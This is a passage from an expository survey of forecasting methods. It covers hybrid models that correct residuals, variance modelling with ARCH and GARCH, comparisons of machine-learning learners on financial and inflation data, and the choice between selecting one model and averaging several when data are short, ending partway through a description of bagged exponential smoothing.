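They compared the rule with always applying the correction, on three combinations of data set and forecaster. The figures are mean squared errors from a single random seed.

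| Data and horizon | No correction | Always corrected | Ridge only, with the rule | Ridge and network, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 hours | 0.396 | 0.467 | 0.394 | 0.378 |
| ETTh1, 336 hours | 0.487 | 0.633 | 0.492 | 0.461 |
| Weather, 96 steps | 0.169 | 0.180 | 0.163 | 0.141 |

Applying the correction everywhere raised the error by 7 to 30%. On ETTh1 it made the forecast worse for about nine in ten combinations of variable and horizon. With the rule, the same kind of correction lowered the error in all three cases. The ridge regression alone was safe but gained little, and at 336 hours it did slightly worse than no correction.

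Across seven benchmark data sets and four forecasters, the full method lowered the average error in 26 of 28 pairs and raised it by less than 1% in the other two. Most gains on the four electricity-transformer data sets, including ETTh1, were around 1%, and the largest gain overall was 21%, on road-traffic data. The method's error on ETTh1 at 96 hours is 0.387 in the main results but 0.378 in the three-way comparison above, so that comparison probably overstates the method's accuracy slightly.

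The gains were largest on data sets with many related variables, and part of them came from those other variables. On household electricity data, the full method cut a simple linear forecaster's error from 0.198 to 0.173, while a version without information from the other variables cut it only to 0.185. A shop with one sales record can't get that part of the gain. The benchmark series also have thousands of validation points, enough for the rule to measure small improvements reliably.

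With little data the check itself becomes noisy. Suppose a correction captures a predictable part worth a fraction $v$ of the noise variance $\sigma^2$, and does so perfectly. Its average gain in squared error is $v\sigma^2$. Over $m$ validation months, the standard error of the measured gain is about $2\sigma^2\sqrt{v/m}$, so the gain divided by its standard error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{mv}$$

With 12 validation months, a gain of 10% is 0.55 standard errors, so the correction passes the validation check about 70% of the time. A worthless correction that makes equally large but random adjustments passes about 30% of the time. The shop would need 160 validation months, or more than 13 years, for the gain to reach two standard errors.

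The rule is still better than always applying the correction, since it rejects most of the worthless corrections. With so few validation months, a forecaster can make the rule safer by requiring the correction to beat the first-stage forecast by a wider margin, or by shrinking the correction towards zero.

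## Does any single learner win on residuals whose variance changes?

The break-even rules for a correction assume that the noise in the residuals has the same variance every month, but in real data the variance often changes. A toy shop's December sales vary more from year to year than its February sales, and forecast errors grow when the economy is unsettled. In *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, Agyekum (2026) used an ARIMA model to forecast Canadian inflation one month ahead. The root-mean-square error was 0.58 percentage points from January 2021 to June 2023, when prices surged, and 0.36 afterwards, so the variance of the errors was about 2.6 times as large during the surge.

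If the spread of a series grows in proportion to its level, as it often does for a growing firm, taking logarithms makes the spread roughly constant. Logarithms don't help when calm and turbulent stretches alternate at the same level, as they do in financial returns, so econometricians model the variance itself in those cases.

### ARCH and GARCH

Robert Engle's ARCH model of 1982 (autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) makes the variance of the next residual depend on the size of the last one:

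$$e_t = \sigma_t\,\eta_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \omega + \alpha\, e_{t-1}^2$$

Here $\eta_t$ is independent noise with mean zero and variance 1, $\omega$ is the lowest possible variance, and $\alpha$ is the share of the last squared residual that carries over. In an example from *ProbRes* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026), $\omega = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so the variance is 1 after a residual of zero and 5.5 after a residual of 3. The long-run variance is 2, and a forecaster who always assumes this value will give ranges that are too wide after calm periods and too narrow after shocks.

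Tim Bollerslev's GARCH model of 1986 adds a memory of the previous variance. In its most common form, GARCH(1,1), it is

$$\sigma_t^2 = \omega + \alpha\, e_{t-1}^2 + \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}^2$$

The variance is now a constant, plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the last squared residual, plus a fraction $\beta$ of the last variance. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, a shock raises the variance at once, and the gap to its long-run level then shrinks by 10% each period, leaving about half after six or seven periods.

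Even three parameters are hard to estimate from a short series. With these values, neighbouring squared residuals have a correlation of 0.14. The standard error of a correlation estimated from 36 residuals is about 0.17, so a forecaster could not tell this process from one with constant variance. It would take about 200 residuals for the correlation to reach two standard errors.

### The mean and the variance are separate targets

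A hybrid's second stage forecasts the expected value of the next residual given the past. In an ARCH or GARCH process that value is always zero, because $\eta_t$ has mean zero. The past predicts how large the next residual will be but not its sign. A learner trained to predict such residuals therefore has no pattern in the mean to learn, however strongly the variance changes.

The BDS (Brock-Dechert-Scheinkman) test checks whether residuals are independent, and a changing variance is enough to make it reject independence. Gnandi, Pokou and Sadefo Kamdem (2026), in *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets*, caution that such a rejection does not by itself justify a neural network. In some processes, though, the variance does affect the mean. If investors demand higher returns in risky periods, a forecast of the variance also helps to forecast the return,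 which econometricians call GARCH-in-mean.

Changing variance also increases the error that comes from estimating a pattern in the mean. When the variance is constant, estimating one coefficient for the dependence of each residual on the one before adds about $1/n$ of the noise variance to the expected squared error. With the ARCH example above and normal noise, it adds about $5/n$, because large residuals tend to come in neighbouring pairs, and a few such pairs can look like a pattern. For 36 residuals, the added error rises from 2.8% to 14% of the noise variance, about as much as five coefficients would add under constant variance. These are large-sample figures, so they are only a rough guide for 36 values.

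### Turbulence makes a short series shorter

Suppose 40 residuals share one unknown mean. Thirty have a standard deviation of 1, and ten from a turbulent stretch have a standard deviation of 4. The variance of their plain average is

$$\frac{30\times 1 + 10\times 16}{40^2} = 0.119$$

An average of $n$ calm values has variance $1/n$, so the 40 values are worth only about eight calm ones. A forecaster who knows the variances can do much better by weighting each value by the inverse of its variance, which gives

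$$\frac{1}{30 + 10/16} = 0.033$$

This is worth about 31 calm values. The table compares these with other ways of estimating the mean from the same data.

| Estimate | Weight of a turbulent value | Variance | Worth in calm values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 0.119 | 8 |
| Median | – | 0.059 | 17 |
| Weights of 1/standard deviation | 1/4 | 0.038 | 26 |
| Calm values only | 0 | 0.033 | 30 |
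| Weights of 1/variance | 1/16 | 0.033 | 31 |

Training a network on squared error resembles taking the plain average, since every window counts equally. The ten turbulent values supply 160 of the 190 units of expected squared noise, or 84%, so they largely determine which way the network's weights move. Turbulent months also distort early stopping, because if one of six validation months is turbulent, the validation score mostly reflects how the network did in that month.

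Training on absolute error, which corresponds to the median, doubles the effective amount of data in this example without requiring the forecaster to know which values are noisy. Support vector regression has a similar advantage because its penalty grows in proportion to the error, not its square, once the error is outside the tolerance. The last three rows require knowledge that the forecaster must get from the same 40 values.

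### Training a network on both at once

A network can estimate the variances itself if it has two outputs per forecast, a mean $\hat\mu_t$ and a variance $\hat\sigma_t^2$. The usual training loss, the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\hat\sigma_t^2 + \frac{(y_t-\hat\mu_t)^2}{2\hat\sigma_t^2}$$

The second term weights each squared error by the inverse of the forecast variance. The first term stops the network from raising every variance to shrink these weighted errors.

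Early in training, the network can lower its loss on windows it forecasts poorly by raising the variance instead of improving the mean. The higher variance reduces the weight of those windows, so the network learns even less from them, although they may contain a real pattern. The network can also make the variance too small, especially when there are few windows. If it fits a target exactly, the loss falls without limit as the forecast variance for that window shrinks towards zero. Adding a variance output to the 12-8-1 network gives it 122 weights for 24 windows, enough to memorise targets in this way.

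Seitzer and colleagues proposed a remedy for the first failure in 2022. It multiplies each window's loss by the current standard deviation, which the training step treats as a fixed number. Training then fits the mean with weights of one over the standard deviation. With this compromise, the data in the 40-value example are still worth 26 calm values.

Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, used this loss on electricity prices from five markets to test whether estimating the spread improves the point forecast. He added a second output to three recent networks: TimeXer, a transformer; GCGNet, which combines a graph network with a variational autoencoder; and CrossLinear, a single-layer convolutional network. He used a Laplace distribution for GCGNet because it matches that network's original loss, absolute error.

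| Network | Squared error, original | Squared error, Halo | Change in squared error | Change in absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeXer | 0.312 | 0.304 | −2.6% | −1.7% |
| GCGNet | 0.344 | 0.287 | −16.5% | −11.0% |
| CrossLinear | 0.310 | 0.298 | −3.7% | −3.9% |

Halo lowered the error in 28 of 30 comparisons. Both exceptions were TimeXer in the German market, where the squared error rose by 6%.

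The gain for TimeXer probably doesn't come from extra tuning. Cataldo tuned the Halo versions and kept the published settings for the originals, but TimeXer with Halo did slightly better with the published settings than with the tuned ones. He doesn't report that check for GCGNet, which had the largest gain. GCGNet normally receives future values of related series, which Cataldo withheld, so its published settings may not suit the test. Every figure comes from a single training run, and gains of 2 to 4% could be close to the variation between seeds.

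Cataldo also cites a contrary result from outside forecasting, a 2023 study by Stirn and colleagues in which four networks made worse point predictions when they also estimated the variance. He suggests the results differ because electricity prices have a changing variance to learn, whereas the data in that study did not. Neither study covers a network trained on a few dozen windows, where the variance estimates would be very noisy.

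### Forecasting the spread separately

ProbRes, the method of Wang and colleagues, leaves the mean forecaster alone and models the variance afterwards:

1. Train any forecaster on the series and compute its residuals.
2. Square the residuals, take logarithms, and train a second forecaster to predict these values from earlier ones. A small neural network is enough.
3. Divide each residual by its predicted standard deviation.
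4. Draw at random from these normalised residuals, multiply each draw by the predicted standard deviation for its date, and add it to the mean forecast. Many repetitions give a distribution of future values.

Taking the logarithm lets an ordinary forecaster predict a variance that is never negative. It also biases the predictions, because the logarithm of squared normal noise averages −1.27 rather than zero. The predicted standard deviations are therefore about 53% of their true size. Step 3 divides by this factor and step 4 multiplies by it, so the bias cancels.

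Wang and colleagues tested ProbRes on simulated GARCH(1,1) series with heavy-tailed noise, using three networks as mean forecasters. They compared it with a bootstrap that draws raw residuals and so ignores the changing variance. ProbRes was less than 1% better on a score for the whole forecast distribution. It was 13 to 16% better on a score that penalises both wide forecast ranges and outcomes outside them, although the margins of error over five repetitions were larger than that gain. The share of outcomes inside its 90% ranges missed the target by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for the bootstrap.

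On three real data sets (exchange rates, S&P 500 industrial shares and electricity use), ProbRes was best or joint best in 23 of 27 comparisons. On the shares, however, it nearly tied with quantile regression, which trains a network to forecast the edges of the range directly. Their distribution scores were 0.816 and 0.817 for one network, 0.811 and 0.813 for another, and equal for the third.

ProbRes is hard to fit on short series because the logarithm of a squared residual is a very noisy target. Normal noise alone gives it a variance of 4.9. If the turbulent residuals among the 40 in the earlier example could be identified exactly from past data, the predictable part of the logarithms would have a variance of 1.4, or 29% of the noise variance. The exact rule for corrections requires at least 19% for a five-parameter model fitted to 33 residuals and 52% for an 11-parameter network, so only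 the smaller model would help.

The random draws are also few. For the shop with 36 training months, using 12 lags for the mean and three for the variance leaves 21 normalised residuals, so each 5% tail of a 90% range depends on a single value.

### Several learners on the same residuals

Stempień and Ślepaczuk (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Financial Forecasting*, compared three learners directly by giving them the same residuals. They used daily returns on the S&P 500 (5,536 values) and Bitcoin (3,285 values). The first stage was either ARIMA or ARFIMA, a variant in which the effect of a shock fades very slowly. The second stage was support vector regression, XGBoost or an LSTM.

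The learners' settings were chosen on validation data, and the learners were retrained regularly on about three years of S&P 500 returns or two years of Bitcoin returns at a time. The test periods ran from 2007 to 2023 for the S&P 500 and from 2018 to 2023 for Bitcoin. The table gives one-day-ahead errors in per cent.

| Series and first stage | Error measure | First stage alone | Plus support vector regression | Plus XGBoost | Plus LSTM |
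|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, ARIMA | Root mean square | 1.289 | 1.307 | 1.308 | 1.311 |
| S&P 500, ARIMA | Mean absolute | 0.832 | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.847 |
| S&P 500, ARFIMA | Root mean square | 1.286 | 1.301 | 1.297 | 1.293 |
| S&P 500, ARFIMA | Mean absolute | 0.828 | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.839 |
| Bitcoin, ARIMA | Root mean square | 3.686 | 3.708 | 3.714 | 3.736 |
| Bitcoin, ARIMA | Mean absolute | 2.423 | 2.455 | 2.456 | 2.491 |
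| Bitcoin, ARFIMA | Root mean square | 3.709 | 3.728 | 3.744 | 3.736 |
| Bitcoin, ARFIMA | Mean absolute | 2.438 | 2.470 | 2.482 | 2.480 |

The best learner changes with the series, the first stage and the error measure. Support vector regression was best in five of the eight rows, including all four for Bitcoin. The LSTM was best in two and XGBoost in one. But the first stage alone beat every learner in every row. The residuals seem to contain almost no predictable mean, so the best learner was the one that added the least error to the first stage's forecast.

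Stempień and Ślepaczuk also tried a second design, which did better. It gives the learner past returns and the statistical model's forecast as inputs. On the S&P 500, support vector regression with the ARFIMA forecast had the lowest root-mean-square error, 1.2811, but the same learner without a statistical forecast scored 1.2812. On Bitcoin, no hybrid or learner beat plain ARIMA.

Ranking the models by trading profit gives a different order again. An LSTM that received the ARIMA forecast had a higher error on Bitcoin than ARIMA, but buying or selling Bitcoin on its forecasts earned 31% a year, against 6% for ARIMA's. The LSTM strategy's returns had a standard deviation of 62% a year and the test covered six years, so its average yearly return has a standard error of about 25 percentage points, and the gap could easily be luck.

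### A study in which one learner always won

Gnandi and colleagues found a consistent winner when they forecast the returns of six exchange-traded funds, which cover US shares, technology, utilities, fossil fuels and renewable energy. Their first stage was a vector autoregression, which forecasts each fund from the past returns of all six. They fitted it with Student-t errors, which make extreme values more likely than normal errors do. They report that such errors helped earlier hybrids of learners and ARIMA models to capture crises.

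For a single series, fitting with Student-t errors gives a residual that lies $z$ scale units from zero a relative weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/\nu}$$

where a lower $\nu$ means heavier tails. With $\nu = 5$, a residual four units out gets 24% of the weight of a residual near zero. The forecaster thus gets some of the benefit of inverse-variance weights without knowing the variances. The Student-t distribution is equivalent to normal noise whose variance is drawn afresh at random each period. Unlike GARCH, it therefore gives no warning of when the variance will be high.

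The Student-t errors lowered the first stage's root-mean-square error by at most 2%, whereas an LSTM trained on the residuals cut it by 31 to 35%. The LSTM had the lowest squared and absolute error for all six funds, ahead of the GRU, support vector regression and a plain neural network. The plain network raised the first stage's root-mean-square error for five of the six funds.

The LSTM's margin is hard to believe. For the S&P 500 fund, it means that past residuals explain 58% of the variance in returns that the first stage could not forecast, whereas the best model in Stempień and Ślepaczuk's test reduced ARIMA's root-mean-square error on the same index by 0.6%. Gnandi and colleagues also fitted the first stage with normal errors. Its accuracy was almost the same, but the LSTM's error for the S&P 500 fund was 0.0130 instead of 0.0093. Both first stages explain very little of the returns,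 so their residuals should be nearly identical, and a learner should predict both sets about equally well. Gnandi and colleagues describe a procedure that uses only past data, but a leak of information from the forecast date would produce results like these.

Even if the LSTM's lead is real, the six funds rise and fall together, so they are not six independent tests. An LSTM was also best on all five assets in Lian and colleagues' study, but it was trained on the volatility series itself. The same kind of network made forecasts worse when it was trained on residuals.

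### Winners that change with the horizon

Of the comparisons with several learners, only Agyekum's uses a series anywhere near as short as those in business. It covers 172 months of Canadian inflation and unemployment, from January 2012 to April 2026. The training set started at about 104 months and grew with each forecast. The learners forecast inflation itself, not ARIMA residuals, from 12 months of both series, so the study is only indirect evidence about hybrids. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points. VAR is a vector autoregression.

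| Months ahead | Forecasts | ARIMA | VAR | Random forest | XGBoost | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 0.486 | 0.570 | 1.123 | 0.920 | 0.964 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 57 | 1.089 | 1.282 | 1.300 | 1.156 | 1.521 | 1.509 |
| 6 | 57 | 1.783 | 2.147 | 1.315 | 1.294 | 2.647 | 3.050 |
| 12 | 45 | 3.320 | 4.057 | 1.069 | 0.943 | 3.030 | 3.343 |

ARIMA performed best at one and three months, and XGBoost at six and twelve. The GRU was the best learner at one month but the worst at six. The ranking also changed with the economic period. During the surge XGBoost performed best at six and twelve months, but after June 2023 the random forest had the lowest error at every horizon beyond one month.

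Agyekum checked the gaps with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the mean difference between two models' squared errors across dates by the standard error of that mean. ARIMA was significantly better than all four learners at one month, and both tree methods were significantly better than ARIMA at six months.

The results at longer horizons have problems. At three months the test favours XGBoost over ARIMA with a p-value of 0.010, but the error table shows a lower error for ARIMA. The test's sign depends only on which model has the lower average squared error, so the two results can't both be right for the same forecasts. At 12 months the test for XGBoost has no value, which Agyekum attributes to a near-zero variance in the differences. A likelier cause is the formula, which sums estimated covariances without weights and can produce a negative variance.

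The tree methods' large lead at 12 months is also suspicious. XGBoost's error was lower a year ahead than three months ahead, in a test period when inflation climbed from near zero to 8.1%. Since trees can hardly forecast above their training range, forecasts made a year before the peak should have missed it by several points. The result would make sense if the training examples included targets from after the forecast date, although Agyekum describes using only the data available at each date. The one-month result is the most reliable in the study because such a leak could hardly arise there.

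### Why the winners differ

Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between series. Trees do badly when a series moves beyond its past range, and a small set of lags is often enough for a one-month forecast. Methods with a linear penalty, such as support vector regression, may do better on residuals whose variance changes, because turbulent days affect their fit less. This might explain why support vector regression was the least harmful learner on Bitcoin, whose returns are about three times as variable as those of the S&P 500, but two series are too few to confirm it.

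Noise in the rankings explains much of the rest. If three equally good learners compete on four independent data sets, the chance that one of them wins all four is 1 in 27, so a mixture of winners is the normal result. Stempień and Ślepaczuk report no significance tests, but the standard-error formula used for validating corrections gives a rough check. On the S&P 500, with about 4,280 test days, correcting ARIMA with support vector regression raised its mean squared error by 2.7%, more than five standard errors, so the harm is real. Support vector regression still beat XGBoost by 0.15% and the LSTM by 0.75%, but the standard error was roughly 0.7% in each case, so the order of the three learners could be due to chance. These figures assume a constant variance and unrelated corrections, and volatility clustering would make the standard errors larger.

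On short series the noise is far greater. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a comparison of machine learning with the Phillips curve, treats even 204 to 208 observations as a modest sample for the Diebold–Mariano test. It applies a correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, which multiplies the test statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N+1-2h+h(h-1)/N}{N}}$$

for $N$ forecasts made $h$ steps ahead. With 206 one-step forecasts the factor is 0.998. In Agyekum's 12-month comparison, with 45 forecasts, it is 0.74. With the shop's 13 forecast origins it is 0.11, so hardly any difference between two learners could reach significance.

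Unequal tuning adds differences unrelated to the learners themselves. Agyekum searched 50 combinations of orders for ARIMA but gave each learner one fixed group of settings. In Lian and colleagues' study, tuning favored the networks instead. Stempień and Ślepaczuk's comparison is fairer in this respect because all three learners went through the same validation procedure. Each study's ranking applies to the learners as tuned, and a different tuning budget could change the order.

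### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

Forecasters who argue that no learner can be best often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning from examples in 1996. Under this theorem, if every possible relationship between inputs and targets is equally likely, all learners have the same expected error on inputs outside their training data. For example, a learner might have to predict whether each of the next three residuals will be positive. If all eight possible outcomes are equally likely whatever happened before, every method gets 1.5 right on average.

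The theorem rules out a learner that is best on every conceivable series, but one learner could still be best on every series a forecaster will ever meet, because real series are not a uniform draw from all conceivable ones. In real series, neighbouring months usually resemble each other and seasonal patterns repeat. An LSTM could win on all real residual series, or a support vector regression could lose on all of them, without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also gives no reason to expect different winners on the S&P 500 and Bitcoin, and it has nothing to do with changing variance. Experiments are needed to show whether one learner dominates in practice.

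### Little of the evidence comes from short series

The experiments that fit learners to residuals come almost entirely from finance. Stempień and Ślepaczuk had thousands of values per series, as did Lian and colleagues, and Gnandi and colleagues also used market returns. Returns are an extreme case because their variance changes strongly and their mean is close to unpredictable. Monthly sales may have a steadier variance and some structure that a first stage misses, such as the effect of a promotion, so a ranking of learners on Bitcoin residuals may not carry over to them.

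None of these studies fits several learners to the ARIMA or ETS residuals of many short monthly series, which would be needed to show that one learner wins for a shop with 36 training months. Such a shop can still take some simple precautions against changing variance. It can take logarithms if its errors grow with sales, train on absolute error, and judge models by both absolute and squared error, so that one unusual December does not determine which model it chooses.

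## Should a forecaster pick one model or average several when data are scarce?

The machine-learning model that best forecast the residuals differed from study to study, and its lead was often small enough to be due to chance. A forecaster therefore can't rely on published rankings and has to choose a model for each series, often from about a dozen validation errors. The alternative is to average the forecasts of several models.

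### How often twelve errors pick the wrong model

Suppose model A really is better than model B. Its expected loss is lower by 0.1, in units where the monthly difference between the two models' losses has a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster scores both on $n$ months and keeps the one with the lower average loss. If the monthly differences are independent, the chance of keeping B is about

$$\Phi(-0.1\sqrt{n})$$

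where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. With 12 errors the forecaster picks the worse model about 36% of the time, and with 120 errors about 14%. Getting the chance down to 5% takes about 271 errors, or more than 22 years of monthly data.

Dependence makes a wrong pick more likely. A model that misses a shift in the level of sales does worse than its rival for several months in a row, and forecasts from neighbouring origins miss the same events. If neighbouring differences between the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12 of them carry about as much information as four independent ones. The chance of a wrong pick then rises to 42% with 12 errors and to 26% with 120.

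Picking the worse of two models often adds little error, because mistakes are common only when the models are close in accuracy. In the example, the wrong pick raises the error by 0.1 in 36% of cases, an average increase of 0.036. With 12 independent errors, the average increase is largest, at about 0.05, when the true gap between the models is about 0.22.

Picking the best of many models also makes its error look smaller than it is. If ten models are equally good and their scores are independent, the best score will be about 1.5 standard errors better than its true value. For normal forecast errors, the mean squared error over 12 months has a standard error of 41% of its true value, so the winner's score would be about 63% too low. In practice all ten models are tested on the same 12 months, so their scores rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.9 between scores, the winner's score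 is still about 20% too low. A forecaster who quotes that score as the error to expect next year will usually see a larger one.

### What a test on held-out data costs

Holding out the shop's last 12 months gives only 12 errors, all from one year, so an unusual year can determine which model is chosen. According to the documentation of the R package *forecast* on R-universe, there are often too few such errors for reliable conclusions, and a penalised measure of fit to the training data is usually better.

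Even a fairly long series provides little data for a holdout test. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS*, a textbook page, trains both methods on 20 years of quarterly Australian cement production and forecasts the following quarters from a single date. ARIMA fitted the training data slightly better, but ETS had a lower root-mean-square error on the test data (0.184 against 0.200). Because all the test errors come from that one date, the 8% gap is weak evidence about which method will do better on the next forecast.

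Rolling-origin evaluation gives more forecast errors from the same data. If the shop makes one-step forecasts from month 24 onwards, it has 24 errors by month 48. In the two-model example, this lowers the chance of a wrong pick only from 36% to 31%. The forecaster must also refit every model at each origin, and the early forecasts come from models trained on about 24 months. Simple models do relatively well with that little data, so the test can favour them over a model that would be better with all 48 months.

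### AICc uses every month for training

Akaike's information criterion avoids the holdout. It starts from the likelihood $L$, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted model, and adds a penalty for each of the $K$ estimated parameters, including the variance of the noise. The corrected version, AICc, adds a second penalty for short series. The textbook chapter *Estimation and order selection* gives formulas for ARIMA that amount to

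$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2K, \qquad \text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2K(K+1)}{T-K-1}$$

for a series of $T$ values. The forecaster fits each candidate once and keeps the one with the lowest AICc. The table shows the total penalty.

| Parameters $K$ | AIC penalty | AICc, 24 values | AICc, 36 values | AICc, 120 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
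| 8 | 16 | 25.6 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| 14 | 28 | 74.7 | 48.0 | 32.0 |

The 12-lag autoregression has 14 parameters, including the variance. With 36 months of data, the small-sample term in AICc raises its penalty from 28 to 48. For normal errors, $-2\log L$ is roughly $T$ times the logarithm of the residual variance, plus a constant. So to beat a one-coefficient model ($K=2$), the 12-lag model would need a residual variance about 70% lower, compared with 49% lower under plain AIC.

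Hyndsight recommends AIC for short series to estimate the one-step error on new data, because there is too little data to hold out a test set. The justification relies on large samples. According to *AIC and Cross Entropy*, the expected AIC matches twice the expected cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the fitted model predicts new data, if the model family contains the true process. A real sales series rarely comes from an ARIMA process, so AICc is an approximation here too. It also measures one-step fit, while the shop may care more about forecasts a year ahead.

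AICc can't choose between ETS and ARIMA, because software computes their likelihoods in different ways. In the cement example, the AICc was −107.3 for ARIMA and −0.6 for ETS. A gap that large between two models of the same class would be overwhelming evidence for the one with the lower AICc, but here ETS forecast better.

AICc also can't be used to compare ARIMA models with different orders of differencing, because the likelihood is calculated on the differenced values, so each model is fitted to different data. One ordinary difference turns 36 monthly values into 35 month-to-month changes, while one seasonal difference turns them into 24 year-on-year changes. The *forecast* package therefore chooses the order of differencing first, with statistical tests, and uses AICc only to choose the remaining orders.

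The formula fails for the 12-8-1 network. With 113 weights and a variance, $K$ is 114 and the denominator $T-K-1$ is −79. Weight decay or early stopping lowers the network's effective number of parameters, but nobody knows that number well enough to use it in the formula. The forecaster therefore has to compare the network with ETS on held-out errors.

### What averaging does to the error

Let $M$ unbiased forecasts have errors with the same variance $s^2$ and the same correlation $r$ between any two. The variance of the average error is the sum of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, divided by $M^2$:

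$$\frac{Ms^2 + M(M-1)\,r s^2}{M^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

When forecast errors have a correlation of $r = 0.8$, averaging two forecasts lowers the error variance by 10%, five forecasts by 16%, and any number by at most 20%. Errors are strongly correlated because every model misses the same noise in the target month. The same limit applies to averaging one network over many seeds, but different kinds of models usually have a lower $r$.

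*Which Model, For Which Variable?* (Fracarolli and Riezler, 2026) uses an identity that gives the exact benefit of averaging for each forecast under squared error, however the models' errors are correlated. For any weights that sum to one, the squared error of the combined forecast equals the weighted mean of the members' squared errors minus the weighted mean of their squared distances from the combined forecast. Suppose two equally weighted models forecast sales of 90 and 110, and the shop sells 104. Their squared errors are 196 and 36, with a mean of 116. Each forecast is 10 away from the combined forecast of 100, so the mean squared distance is 100 and the combined forecast has a squared error of 116 − 100 = 16. With non-negative weights, the combined forecast can't do worse than its members do on average, but it can do worse than the best of them.

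Averaging also shrinks uncertain effects. For example, if the inputs are uncorrelated, giving equal weight to a model with one lag and a model with three keeps the first lag's effect in full and halves the effects of the other two. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, compare the errors from selection and averaging for nested linear models, where each candidate adds one term to the one before. Let $q = n\theta^2/\sigma^2$ be the strength of a term, its true contribution relative to the noise in estimating it. In units of $\sigma^2/n$, the term adds $\min(q, 1)$ to the expected squared error under the best cutoff and $q/(1+q)$ under the best averaging weights.

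| Strength $q$ | Cost of picking | Cost of averaging | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 9% |

Averaging reduces error most at $q = 1$, where keeping and dropping the term add the same amount of error, as with the break-even coefficient of 0.16 for 36 observations. Cui and Yang show that the overall gain from averaging depends on how much of the error from selection comes from terms near this strength. The gain is negligible if a series has only two strong effects.

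These formulas assume that the terms are ordered by strength and that the forecaster knows the best cutoff and weights. They also assume fixed inputs and independent errors of constant variance, which lagged sales satisfy only roughly. Cui and Yang add a diagnostic that uses the data to estimate the possible gain and gives confidence intervals when the errors are normal. With a few dozen observations, that estimate will be uncertain.

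### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

It seems wasteful to give a good model and a mediocre one the same weight. Bates and Granger derived the weights with the lowest error variance in 1969. For two unbiased forecasts with error standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, the weight on A is

$$w_A = \frac{s_B^2 - r s_A s_B}{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2 r s_A s_B}$$

Let $s_A = 1$, $s_B = 1.1$ and $r = 0.8$. The formula gives A a weight of 73%, and the combined error variance is 0.968. Equal weights give 0.993, and A alone gives 1. The best weights thus reduce the error variance by only 2.5% compared with equal weights.

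The forecaster has to estimate the weight, which amounts to fitting a regression with one coefficient. By the large-sample rule, estimating it from $n$ past errors adds about $0.968/n$ to the mean squared error. With 12 errors that is 0.08, which brings the total to 1.05, worse than using equal weights or A alone. The estimated weight matches the equal one at about 40 errors. Five models need four weights, and estimating them from 12 errors raises the mean squared error by about a third of the error variance.

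Strong correlation also makes the weights unstable. If $r$ is 0.95 in the same example, the formula gives A a weight of 138% and B a weight of −38%, and a small error in the estimate of $r$ would change them greatly.

Simple averages often beat weights that should be optimal, a pattern economists call the forecast combination puzzle. The name comes from Stock and Watson's work in 2004. In 2009, Smith and Wallis attributed the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises their argument that a simple average can beat estimated weights when the best weights are close to equal. *From Many Models, One* (2025) describes a later result by Elliott and Liao that, under realistic patterns of error covariance, the gain from optimal weights can be small even if the forecaster knows them exactly.

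Equal weights are optimal when the forecasts have equal variances and equal correlations. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) argues that equal performance is a plausible default assumption when nobody knows which forecast is best. A forecaster with only 12 errors for comparing models is close to that position.

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, think estimation error only partly explains the puzzle. They separate combining for adaptation, which aims to match the best candidate, from combining for improvement, which aims to beat all of them. A method designed for one aim can do badly at the other. Their procedure reweights forecasts by past performance and includes the simple average among the candidates, so the average ends up with most of the weight if it is hard to beat.

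*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that, in general settings, the usual tests of forecast accuracy can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because uncertainty in the underlying models is much larger than the effect of the weights. So a study that finds no significant difference between the two doesn't show that they are equally good.

Some newer methods estimate fewer quantities or learn them from other data. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) adjusts the average forecast for its past errors, so it needs only one correction instead of one for each model. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a network on simulated mixtures of ETS and ARIMA series, where the true weights are known, so the weights don't have to be estimated from the short series.

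### Bagged exponential smoothing, step by step

A forecaster with a single short series and a single method can still build a pool to average by bagging, that is, by fitting the method to many resampled versions of the data. Drawing months at random would destroy the trend, the season and the dependence between neighbours. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benítez (2016), in *Bagging exponential smoothing methods using STL decomposition and Box–Cox transformation*, therefore resample only what is left after removing trend and season:

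1. Apply a Box–Cox transformation, a family that includes the logarithm, so that the spread of the series stays roughly constant as its level changes.
2. Split the transformed series into trend, season and remainder with STL, a procedure based on repeated local regressions. A yearly series has no season, so a single local regression separates trend from remainder.
3. Resample the remainder with the moving block bootstrap. It picks blocks of consecutive values at random, overlaps allowed, and joins them until they cover the length of the series. Dependence inside each block survives.
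4. Add the trend and season back and reverse the transformation. The result is a new series that could plausibly have occurred.
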